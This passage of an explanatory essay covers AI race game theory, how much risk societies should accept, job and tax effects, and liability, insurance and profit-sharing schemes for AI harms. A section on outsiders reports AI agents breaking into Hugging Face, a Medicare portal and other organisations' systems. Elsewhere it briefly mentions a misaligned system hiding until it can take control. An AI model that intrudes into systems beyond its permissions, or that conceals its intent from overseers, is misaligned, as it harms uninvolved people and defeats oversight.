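| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk. So does more information, because a leader who can see that a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. But when $\mu$ and $e$ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. If $\mu$ is 10 and $e$ is 1, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak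 team is less likely to beat four others than one.

Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. With two uninformed teams and $\mu$ equal to 1, halving enmity $e$ eliminates it. If the model is right about information, governments that collect progress reports from developers should not share them with competitors. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other.

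Some models of the race assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In Polborn's model, every player's technology can cause one, so the least careful player determines the risk for everybody. A player who is more careful than that loses ground without making anyone safer. All the players therefore end up equally reckless, and how reckless they can be depends only on the one who most wants to win. Two rivals are usually worse than several, provided that the gain from winning is much smaller than the loss from a disaster, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals.

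Polborn and two co-authors later reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In their model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry has a fixed pool of resources, splitting it among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a disaster more likely when AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

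They do so because a disaster would reach them whether they raced or not, as Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Suppose that five firms race and the chance of disaster is 30 per cent whoever wins. Success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a disaster costs each firm 10. A firm that races can expect

$$0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = -1.6$$

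If one of the five drops out while the others continue, its expected payoff is $-3$. It therefore races, although all five would be better off, with a payoff of zero, if nobody raced. Dropping out would be the better choice only if doing so reduced the chance of disaster below 16 per cent.

This gives firms a selfish reason to want rules that bind all of them, which may partly explain why developers call for slower development while continuing to race. A firm that could convincingly commit to caution might also lead its rivals to slow down. In a market with few firms, taking resources away from them delays AGI but can also make it less safe, because firms spend some of their resources on precautions.

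Competition can also delay a technology. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. So having fewer developers is not necessarily safer. Still, the rising price of rented chips suggests that AI developers compete for a limited pool of resources, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume. This is some evidence for their result over Polborn's earlier one, though a merger could still leave two bitter rivals.

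### A disaster that drops out of the calculation

Many people expect a big enough danger to deter anyone from racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how this can fail. One of two states is about to deploy AGI. Let $V$ be its value, $I$ the cost of deploying it, $\pi$ the chance that it is safe and $D$ the damage to each state if it is not. If the first state to deploy takes everything, the leader and the follower can expect

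$$L=\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I, \qquad F=-(1-\pi)D$$

The damage $D$ is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out of the difference between the two payoffs, $L-F=\pi V-I$. A state that compares leading with following therefore deploys whenever $V$ is greater than $I/\pi$, however large $D$ is. If $I$ is 1, $\pi$ is one half and $D$ is 100, the state deploys once $V$ passes 2, but deployment is worth more than doing nothing only if $V$ is greater than 102. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it grows as $D$ increases.

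A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to race. If it puts its own chance of safety at $\pi_1$ and the rival's at $\pi_2$, leading is worth an additional $D(\pi_1-\pi_2)$. With $D$ at 100 and chances of 60 and 50 per cent, this "saviour premium" is 10. The state would give up 1 to go first even if the AI had no other value to it. Both rivals can reason this way, though at least one must be wrong about being more careful.

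The damage cancels only because the follower expects the leader to deploy either way. If waiting might persuade the other side to wait too, the damage counts again. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who find that mutual restraint can be stable before a race starts if the damage from misalignment exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan's model describes a race already under way, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that governments should negotiate before either side believes the other is about to finish.

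### When both sides would rather stop

Katzke and Futerman show how a state can rationally accept a danger to everyone to avoid a loss of its own. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, so it builds. If China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the risk of disaster for humanity is 2 per cent if the United States does not build and at least 10 per cent if it does.

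Even so, both states may prefer that neither builds, as in any trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise grants many of race supporters' assumptions and finds that racing is generally in nobody's interest. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. A state therefore loses 8 by racing when its rival holds back, but only 1 by holding back when its rival races. Each side should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than one in nine, or about 11 per cent.

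A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the chance of disaster determines whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. If the other side holds back, a state that builds alone gains $G$ with probability $1-p$ and loses $W$ with probability $p$, while mutual restraint gives it zero. The state prefers restraint once $p$ exceeds $G/(G+W)$, the same threshold as for a single developer. The race therefore becomes a trust dilemma above a risk of 10 per cent if a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and above 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

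In this model, fear of losing to a rival changes how much each side must trust the other, but it does not move the dividing line. Suppose that $G$ is 1, $W$ is 9 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, and that each side would have an even chance of winning if both raced. If a rival's victory means a loss of 1 for a state, the state should hold back when it is more than 44 per cent sure that the rival will do the same. If a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the state must be more than 80 per cent sure.

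Inspections can provide some of that confidence but may also reveal military secrets, as Katzke and Futerman accept. They draw on arms control research to argue that inspection works best when a weapons programme looks different from civilian work and is separate from the rest of the economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need huge data centres that outsiders could see. Their view looks less convincing now that companies use the same data centres and staff to train frontier models and serve ordinary customers.

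### The case for accepting some risk

So far the gains from success have been arbitrary numbers. If AI could make everyone many times richer or cure most diseases, people would also lose a great deal by refusing all risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk a benevolent planner should accept on everyone's behalf.

In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction each year it is in use. The planner decides when to stop. At the start, people value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. As they get richer, this multiple rises, because they have more to lose and extra consumption adds less to their lives. The planner should stop when the multiple reaches

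$$\frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{extinction risk}}=\frac{0.10}{0.01}=10$$

If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner runs AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows about 55-fold and the chance of extinction is 33 per cent. If the benefit of extra consumption declines somewhat faster, the planner stops after four and a half years, with an extinction risk of about 4 per cent. Economists consider both assumptions reasonable, so two careful planners who agreed about the technology could still differ greatly on how much risk to take.

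Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives. A tenth car benefits someone less than the first did, but an extra decade of healthy life may be worth as much as the one before. Someone who cared only about her life expectancy would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of dying for a technology that would otherwise double her remaining years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because without it everyone alive today will die of ageing or something else. In one simple case, people have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy young adult. Developing it would then lengthen their lives on average if the chance of disaster were below 97 per cent.

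This does not mean they should take the risk at once, since waiting might make it smaller. How long a person should want to wait depends on her age and health. Suppose that ten more years of research would cut the chance of disaster from 20 to 10 per cent. Ignoring the ten years themselves, which are short beside 1,400, she gains from waiting if her chance of surviving them is greater than

$$\frac{1-0.2}{1-0.1}\approx 0.89$$

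A healthy 30-year-old in a rich country easily passes that test, but an 80-year-old doesn't. Someone with a fatal illness might want superintelligence this year at almost any risk, and someone with a hard life has less to lose than someone with a comfortable one. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pause briefly before full deployment.

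Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, and he does not present the result as his final view. If future generations count too, the result can reverse. In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The comparison with fatal illness also assumes that medicine would achieve little without superintelligence. If less powerful AI could help scientists slow ageing within a few decades, far fewer people would die because of the delay, and the threshold for acceptable risk would drop.

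Neither Jones nor Bostrom shows that the present race is worth its risks. Jones's model has a planner who decides for everyone. Currie, in a bachelor's thesis that adds rivals to this kind of model, observes that real AI development is likely to be competitive. A developer that wants to finish first has little reason to wait an extra year to make other people safer.

### Imposing a risk on other people

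Surgeons normally need a patient's consent, however good the odds, so Bostrom's comparison raises the question of who could consent for humanity. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa, writing in *The Indian Express*, ask why companies that gain from moving first still largely decide how fast to proceed. They point out that each company can consider its own conduct responsible even though the race as a whole is not.

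Requiring everyone's consent to every risk would stop almost all activity. Even driving to work slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving may pass this test, because most people benefit from roads and most drivers impose similar risks on each other. A race to superintelligence is less likely to pass, because a few companies impose the risk on billions of people who cannot impose anything similar in return, and many of those people are not assured a share of the gains.

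It is also not enough that the developers understand the technology better than anyone else. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing best does not give a person the right to rule. Experts are better placed to estimate $p$, the chance of disaster, but they have no special authority over how much other people should value their own lives or a richer future. Those values determine $G$ and $W$.

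Societies let experts make some binding decisions. Central banks set interest rates without a public vote, and Rost notes that this works because legislatures can judge the banks' performance and take the power back. Voters could judge an AI company by its record with weaker models, but a first superintelligence would have no record, and if it failed, there might be nobody able to take the power back.

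The way people decide together can matter as much as what they want. Suppose five people would accept risks of up to 1, 5, 20, 40 and 91 per cent. If all of them must agree, they accept no more than 1 per cent. A majority vote accepts up to 20 per cent. If any of them can go ahead alone, they are all exposed to a risk of up to 91 per cent. A race between independent developers is closest to this last case. But requiring unanimous consent would let one very cautious person deny a cure to everyone else.

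Elections don't settle the matter as easily as the example does, even if a majority vote seems a reasonable compromise. Voters choose between parties on dozens of issues, so a candidate who wins on tax policy has not received permission to risk extinction. An American election also gives no say to people in other countries, or to children who would have to live with the result. A referendum on a stated level of risk would be better evidence of consent, at least for the adults of the country that held it.

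Opinion polls are much weaker than a vote, but they give some idea of what people think. Sixty-three per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2 per cent said too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll of October 2025, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites both polls, which were found by an AI agent. They suggest that few Americans want a faster race, but they do not show how much risk people would accept, because neither question mentions what they might gain.

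The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". These two conditions roughly correspond to estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. More than 133,000 people had signed the statement by the time Rost wrote. Because they chose to sign, their number shows that many people feel strongly but is weak evidence of what most people think. The statement also doesn't specify which public would have to agree or how to measure its agreement.

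Pollsters could get closer to an answer by asking people in many countries what chance of disaster they would accept for a specified benefit, such as twenty more years of healthy life. They could vary the odds, say who would receive the benefit, and ask again after people had heard arguments from both sides. According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. If most people said they would accept only 1 per cent, then by their own estimates these two developers would be running a risk at least ten times greater than the public would accept.

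## Who would lose, and who would be compensated

People can sometimes be compensated for harm from a risk they would have refused. In a fast transition that went badly, a person's losses would depend on what she lived on beforehand. An engineer who owned shares in an AI company might lose his job and still end up richer, while a clerk without savings would lose her job and have nothing to offset the loss. A country that taxed the winning companies could support its unemployed, but one that only bought those companies' services might not be able to. Extinction would remove these differences, because everyone would die, including the developers, and nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

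### Young people in exposed jobs

Most adults depend on wages, their own or a relative's, and in late 2026 economists disagreed about whether AI had begun to take them away. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used payroll records from the company ADP to follow American workers aged 22 to 25. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed group is therefore about 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace:

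$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 0.19$$

A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and companies mostly hired fewer beginners, so the figure does not mean that one young worker in five has been dismissed. Base pay has hardly changed, there is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and there is no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

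Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the kind of knowledge a job requires may explain the difference between age groups. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on what textbooks and written procedures can teach, which language models reproduce well, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on practice and mentoring. If this is right, a company that stops hiring beginners saves money now but trains fewer of the experienced people it will want in ten years.

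They do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before people used generative AI widely. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

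Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no evidence in the US government's monthly household survey that AI had harmed graduates' employment. They expected any harm to appear first among new graduates, in the summer, and in 2026, which they think may be the first year when AI was used widely enough at work to have an effect. Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) reports that they put unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 who had not gone on to further study at 7.3 per cent that summer, within the range of 6.3 to 7.8 per cent since 2022. The rate had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate had not risen significantly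 either.

Both results could be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed in the household survey, but the payroll data show one fewer young programmer. She has a worse job and slower training, neither of which an unemployment rate can measure. A survey estimate of unemployment can also miss a small change.

Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming told NPR that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out (OPB, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less willing to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done from home. Fairlie and Wu find some link between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after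 allowing for remote work. The evidence supports concern about beginners in some occupations, but not the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment. Fairlie and Wu warn that graduates from 2027 onwards could fare worse if companies use AI more heavily.

Unemployment insurance, the main American public programme for lost wages, generally requires recent earnings, so it pays a worker who loses a job but not a graduate who cannot find a first one. If AI reduces hiring more than it causes dismissals, the programme will not help many of the people affected.

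### When employers no longer need workers

New programmes would need political support, and a rapid transition could weaken the people who want them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that the rich and powerful accepted public schooling, pensions and wider voting rights partly because they needed workers. Riots and strikes threatened their safety and stopped their factories. If AI and robots can do the work, owners lose nothing from a strike and no longer gain from a healthy, educated population. Carvalho thinks elites would then have no material reason to pay for a universal basic income, the regular payment to everyone that many technologists expect to replace wages. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about gradual disempowerment.

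Carvalho compares this future unfavourably with feudalism. A feudal lord depended on peasants, a steward, a blacksmith and many others, and had obligations to them. An owner of robots might not depend on anyone. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays its workers and buys what it needs, and the state taxes each step. If the factory made robots that farmed the family's land and ran its household, the family could live in luxury without buying or selling anything, and the state would have few transactions left to tax.

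Carvalho calls all this a tail risk and says he is describing a worst case. Previous waves of automation created new kinds of work, but he expects AI to be different because it automates thinking, the work people moved into when machines took over physical labour.

Pensioners are a difficult case for his argument. They have no labour to withdraw, yet they receive generous benefits in many democracies because they vote in large numbers and their children support them. Carvalho could reply that governments respect elections partly because they need the cooperation of people who work. Oil states offer some evidence. Many governments that get their revenue from oil rather than taxes give their citizens little say, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. This suggests workers should secure a legal claim on AI profits while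 employers still need them, which in a rapid transition would be only a few years.

### Countries without compute

Governments that want to compensate their workers need something to tax, and most countries have neither a frontier developer nor much of the world's compute. In a hypothetical country with neither, companies pay office workers $100 million a year, and the government collects $25 million of it in income tax. The companies then replace these workers with an AI service that costs $40 million. Their profits rise by $60 million, and a 25 per cent profits tax collects $15 million of that. The government loses $10 million in revenue just as thousands of people apply for benefits.

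The government would collect little tax on the $40 million that went abroad. Carvalho explains that an AI company can place its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its local subsidiary for using it, so the subsidiary reports almost no profit. The government could tax consumption instead, but such taxes fall hardest on the poor and raise little when many people have no income to spend.

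A country whose workers serve foreign customers is even worse off. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the Philippines loses the wages and the export earnings, and the savings go to the bank in the United States. An American fund for displaced workers would not normally pay anyone in Manila.

Dependence on foreign AI also gives the supplier's government power. Carvalho compares a cut-off to a national strike imposed from outside, because a country's companies and ministries would lose much of their workforce at once. He adds that a supplier could instead make the AI agents worse, and the customer might be unable to prove it. Washington's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models, lasted 18 days. Soon afterwards OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the American government's request and limited the model to a small group of approved partners,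 according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes giving Trump administration 5% equity stake*. Neither decision required the consent of the foreign customers it affected.

Carvalho's account depends on powerful AI staying expensive. If it became cheap to build and run, he thinks every country could have its own system and threats to withhold access would no longer work. A country that could manage with an open-weight model several months behind the frontier would already have some protection. He still expects a few companies to make large profits, because firms that sell AI applications might dominate their markets as Google and Amazon did in parts of the internet.

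Cheap AI would not protect these countries from an accident elsewhere. An engineered pandemic or an escaped AI system would reach people whose governments had no say in the project that caused it, and those people would probably have to seek compensation in the developer's country. They might not even know who was responsible, as the victims of the Bhopal disaster did. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal owned by the Indian subsidiary of an American company, Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. An American court sent the victims' claims to India in 1986. The Indian government, which had asked for $3.3 billion, settled for $470 million in 1989.

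### Outsiders whose systems AI agents entered

AI developers have already caused smaller harms to people who had no part in their decisions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only four days later, on 20 July, according to its August technical report. Outside investigators published their findings on 26 August, six weeks after the attack.

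Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured evaluations, some as early as April. The public learned of this at least three months after the earliest tests. An OpenAI agent also gained access to files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Australians can't easily avoid a government health service, and they had no say in what OpenAI's agents did.

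When someone breaks into a system, the organisation that owns it usually pays first, because it has to find out what happened, repair the damage and warn its users. It can ask the developer for the money afterwards, but a company that relies on the developer's models may not want to sue. Australia's planned regulator could impose large fines, but the money normally goes to the government rather than to the people whose files someone opened.

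Individuals have a weaker claim than companies, because their loss is often a fear that their information will be misused. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone is not enough to sue for damages in federal court. Someone whose medical history leaks may therefore have to wait until a criminal uses it, and then prove where the criminal got it.

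These breaches did far less damage than a catastrophe would, but they show that compensation depends heavily on disclosure. Victims cannot claim anything if they don't know that an AI agent entered their systems. A law requiring developers to notify victims within, say, 72 hours of discovering a breach would help, but OpenAI could not have notified them within 72 hours of the attack itself, because it did not yet know that its agents were involved.

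### People not yet born

Unlike today's customers and workers, people who will be born in 2090 cannot boycott a company or leave it. They also cannot buy shares in a safer competitor or pay today's developers to slow down. Markets take account of them only through living people who care about them, or through investors who expect to sell them something.

Investors also count distant losses at a steep discount. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a loss of $1 trillion a hundred years from now is worth

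$$\frac{\$1\text{ trillion}}{1.05^{100}}\approx \$7.6\text{ billion}$$

today. Discounting makes sense for money, because $7.6 billion invested now at that rate would grow to $1 trillion. It makes less sense for deaths, since nobody can set aside a life today and return more lives later. The calculation also assumes that somebody makes the investment and leaves it for the victims.

Courts normally hear claims from people who exist and have suffered an injury, but there are exceptions. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children sue over logging on behalf of unborn generations. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden until after 2030, when it would restrict the freedom of the young people who had sued. In both cases, though, the claimants were alive and a working government could carry out the court's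 orders. After an irreversible loss of control, there might be no such government.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit identified a further difficulty. A major decision about technology changes whom people meet and when they have children, so within a few generations it also changes who is born. Someone born into a bad future could not say that a more careful policy would have made her better off, because under that policy she would never have existed. The law of damages compares a victim's position with the one she would otherwise have had, but in this case there is no such position to compare. If humanity went extinct, the generations that were never born would not be victims in the usual sense. Some philosophers regard their absence as by far the greatest loss, while others think that people who never exist cannot lose anything, but under either view they could not be compensated.

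### Why liability fails for the largest harms

Lawsuits help only people who have been legally wronged. A clerk whose employer replaces her with software normally has no claim against the developer, and a country has no claim to the tax revenue it loses. Liability therefore matters mainly for accidents and misuse, where it can compensate victims and make companies consider harms they would otherwise ignore.

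Liability does both jobs badly when the harm is larger than the company. Let $p$ be the chance of a disaster, $D$ the damage and $A$ the value of everything the company owns. The most it can expect to pay is

$$p \times \min(D, A)$$

A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, however much harm it causes. If it has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $5 billion. A $7 billion precaution that removed the danger would benefit society but leave the company $2 billion worse off. Raising the potential harm to $10 trillion would not change what the company expects to pay.

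The company's expected payment is even lower if victims might not be able to prove their case. After an engineered pandemic, investigators might find that the attacker had used several models, including an open-weight model whose developer kept no record of who downloaded it. If there were only an even chance of holding the right company responsible, the expected payment would fall from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. If nobody survived to sue, it would be zero, so the law gives developers the least incentive to prevent the worst outcome. The people running a developer would still have a reason to be careful, because they want to live, but the arguments about racing show that this may not be enough.

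### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make developers pay for disasters that nobody could sue over. He argues that courts should add punitive damages when an AI system causes harm that could easily have been much worse. People hurt in small accidents would, in effect, collect damages on behalf of those a catastrophe would harm. Weil would also apply strict liability to much of AI development, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

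Let $c$ be the chance of an uncompensable catastrophe, $D$ its size and $w$ the chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. For the developer to expect to pay for the catastrophe in full, each smaller accident must cost it an additional

$$\frac{cD}{w}$$

A one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the chance of an accident that reveals the risk is 2 per cent, the punitive award should be $50 billion, which a company worth $500 billion could pay. But if the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the award rises to $5 trillion, which the company couldn't pay, so this remedy fails too. Weil's proposal works best when the risk of catastrophe is small and there is usually some warning.

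Courts would have trouble applying it. American law usually reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would relax. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2003 that the Constitution seldom permits punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. An accident that did $100 million of harm could therefore support punitive damages of about $900 million, less than a fiftieth of the $50 billion in the example.

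A court would also have to estimate how close an accident came to catastrophe. That would be hard for the attack on Hugging Face. One expert might compare it to an attempted takeover, as Paul Christiano did with a similar incident, while another could answer that the agents showed no sign of trying to harm anyone. The jury would have to set damages for a risk that specialists cannot estimate to within a factor of ten. If a misaligned system behaved well until it was strong enough to take control, there would be no earlier accident for a court to penalize.

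### Insurance and the nuclear model

Weil also supports compulsory insurance, as many countries require for drivers. An insurer would pay victims even if the developer went bankrupt. It would also have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards before any harm occurred, and to charge more if they were poor. A premium due this year may influence a company's directors more than the possibility of a future lawsuit.

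Insurers don't have enough capital to cover the largest harms. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together hold less than $1 trillion, and they need it for hurricanes, earthquakes and other risks too. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. Cristian Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also worries about a winner's curse, in which the insurer that most underestimates an unfamiliar risk offers the lowest price and gets the business.

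Trout recommends copying the arrangements for nuclear power, which faced similar problems in the 1950s. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, the operator of a reactor bears the cost of an accident whoever caused it. Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If that runs out, every operator in the country pays up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides whether to provide more than that.

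Nuclear companies share the payments for an accident at any one company's plant, which gives them a reason to care about each other's safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A similar pool for five frontier AI developers, each responsible for up to $50 billion, would provide up to $250 billion for the victims of any one of them. It would give each developer a financial reason to want its rivals inspected. But the companies would have to open their laboratories to competitors, or to an inspector they all trusted with their secrets.

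A cap on liability would give the company taking the risk less reason to avoid it. Without a cap, the company worth $500 billion would expect to pay $5 billion for its 1 per cent chance of disaster. If the law capped its share at $50 billion, it would expect to pay only $500 million, plus its contributions to other companies' accidents. Victims would get their money more reliably, from more companies. Trout expects insurers to make up for some of the lost incentive by monitoring developers and lobbying for stricter rules.

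Removing the cap on liability does not ensure that a company can pay. Japanese law set no limit on what Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, owed after the 2011 disaster, but it required only 120 billion yen of cover. Compensation came to more than 10 trillion yen, over 80 times as much. Tepco could not pay, so the Japanese government financed the payments and took control of the company. A government that can do this after a regional disaster might not be able to after a global one, and a small country certainly could not compensate an American AI company's foreign victims.

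### A share of the profits

Workers and countries that lose from a successful transition need a claim on the winners' profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that are enormous relative to the world economy. In their illustration, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. If the world produced $120 trillion a year and a company earned 2 per cent of it, or $2.4 trillion, it would owe

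$$0.01 \times 0.9\% + 0.20 \times 1\% = 0.209\%$$

of world output, about $250 billion.

Companies might agree to this because most of them expect never to earn so much, so the promise costs them little today. It could also help people everywhere, including those in countries that cannot tax the company. But the money would be hard to collect, because a company with profits on that scale could move them to a subsidiary that had not signed, or use its influence to have the promise cancelled. If Carvalho is right about bargaining power, the beneficiaries would be weakest when payment was due.

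Giving the public shares now would leave less to a future promise. Several American proposals in 2026 would do this:

| Proposal | Size | Who would hold the shares | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 5% of each leading developer | A fund backed by the US government | Reported; would probably need Congress |
| Sanders | A one-time 50% tax on major AI companies' stock | A public AI wealth fund | Bill introduced in June; no progress by the following month |
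| Anthropic | 5% of its own shares, perhaps more later | A fund inside the company | Shares transferred |
| Musk | One SpaceX share for every American child | The children | Pledged for 2027 |

dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) describes Sam Altman's plan as partly an effort to secure good relations with the Trump administration. President Trump said in June that the American public could become "a partner with the companies", and added that his economic ideas and Senator Bernie Sanders's were in some ways not far apart, according to Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. Officials had discussed using the returns to pay American households a dividend.

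The dividend would be small unless the companies grew enormously. If the leading developers were together worth $10 trillion and paid out 3 per cent of their value each year, a 5 per cent stake would bring in $15 billion a year, or about $44 for each American. Sanders's 50 per cent stake would bring in about $440 for each American. If a rapid transition made the companies ten times as valuable, the payments would rise to about $440 and $4,400. Elon Musk's pledge is smaller. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) valued it in October at about $10.7 billion, or one $146 share for each of 73 million children.

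Anthropic's fund has the most detailed terms. Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026) reports that the company transferred about 847 million shares to the fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) charged in its November offering. The board may add up to 2 per cent of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50 per cent above the previous milestone. A tenfold rise would pass five milestones, which could bring the fund's stake to 15 per cent. The co-founders have separately promised to give away 80 per cent of their own holdings.

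The fund's shares do not give the public a vote, because shares of their class generally carry none, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic: Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?* The fund also does not promise a payment to anyone in particular. It is a limited liability company owned by Anthropic, and Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* explains that such a company can pay individuals directly, which an ordinary charity could not. The fund also has to disclose less than a private foundation and is exempt from the rule that foundations distribute at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told the Associated Press that the announcement reflected "more of an intention to do things in the future". Anthropic says that the fund may help workers displaced by AI, but those workers cannot demand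 money from it.

Public ownership could also make governments less careful. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever it stopped the company from releasing a dangerous model. A small stake held by an independent fund that could not influence regulators would create less of a conflict of interest.

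Most of these plans would help only Americans, and they would pay the most when AI succeeds. A developer's shares could become worthless after a serious accident, just when victims needed the money, so a public stake compensates workers who lose out when AI succeeds but not accident victims. To protect both groups, a country would need shares in the profits and separate insurance for accidents.

### Paying before the harm

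A government could instead charge developers for the risk they create. A company with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm would pay $10 billion a year, whether or not anything happened. It would then have reason to buy the $7 billion precaution, even though it could never pay for the whole disaster. The charge doesn't depend on finding the culprit afterwards, and it applies to extinction as well as smaller disasters.

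Officials would have to estimate the danger without any past accident to guide them, and developers would dispute their estimates. If officials put the chance at 0.1 per cent when it was 1 per cent, the charge would be only $1 billion and the company would again refuse the precaution. A very high estimate would amount to a ban. A country that imposed the charge alone might drive developers abroad, and a country that kept all the revenue would be taking payment for a risk to people in other countries.

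Revenue from taxing AI companies could pay displaced workers and support countries that have no such companies. Nobody could be compensated for extinction, so the money would help with that risk only if governments spent it beforehand on making extinction less likely, for example on outside testing of models or on defences against engineered diseases.
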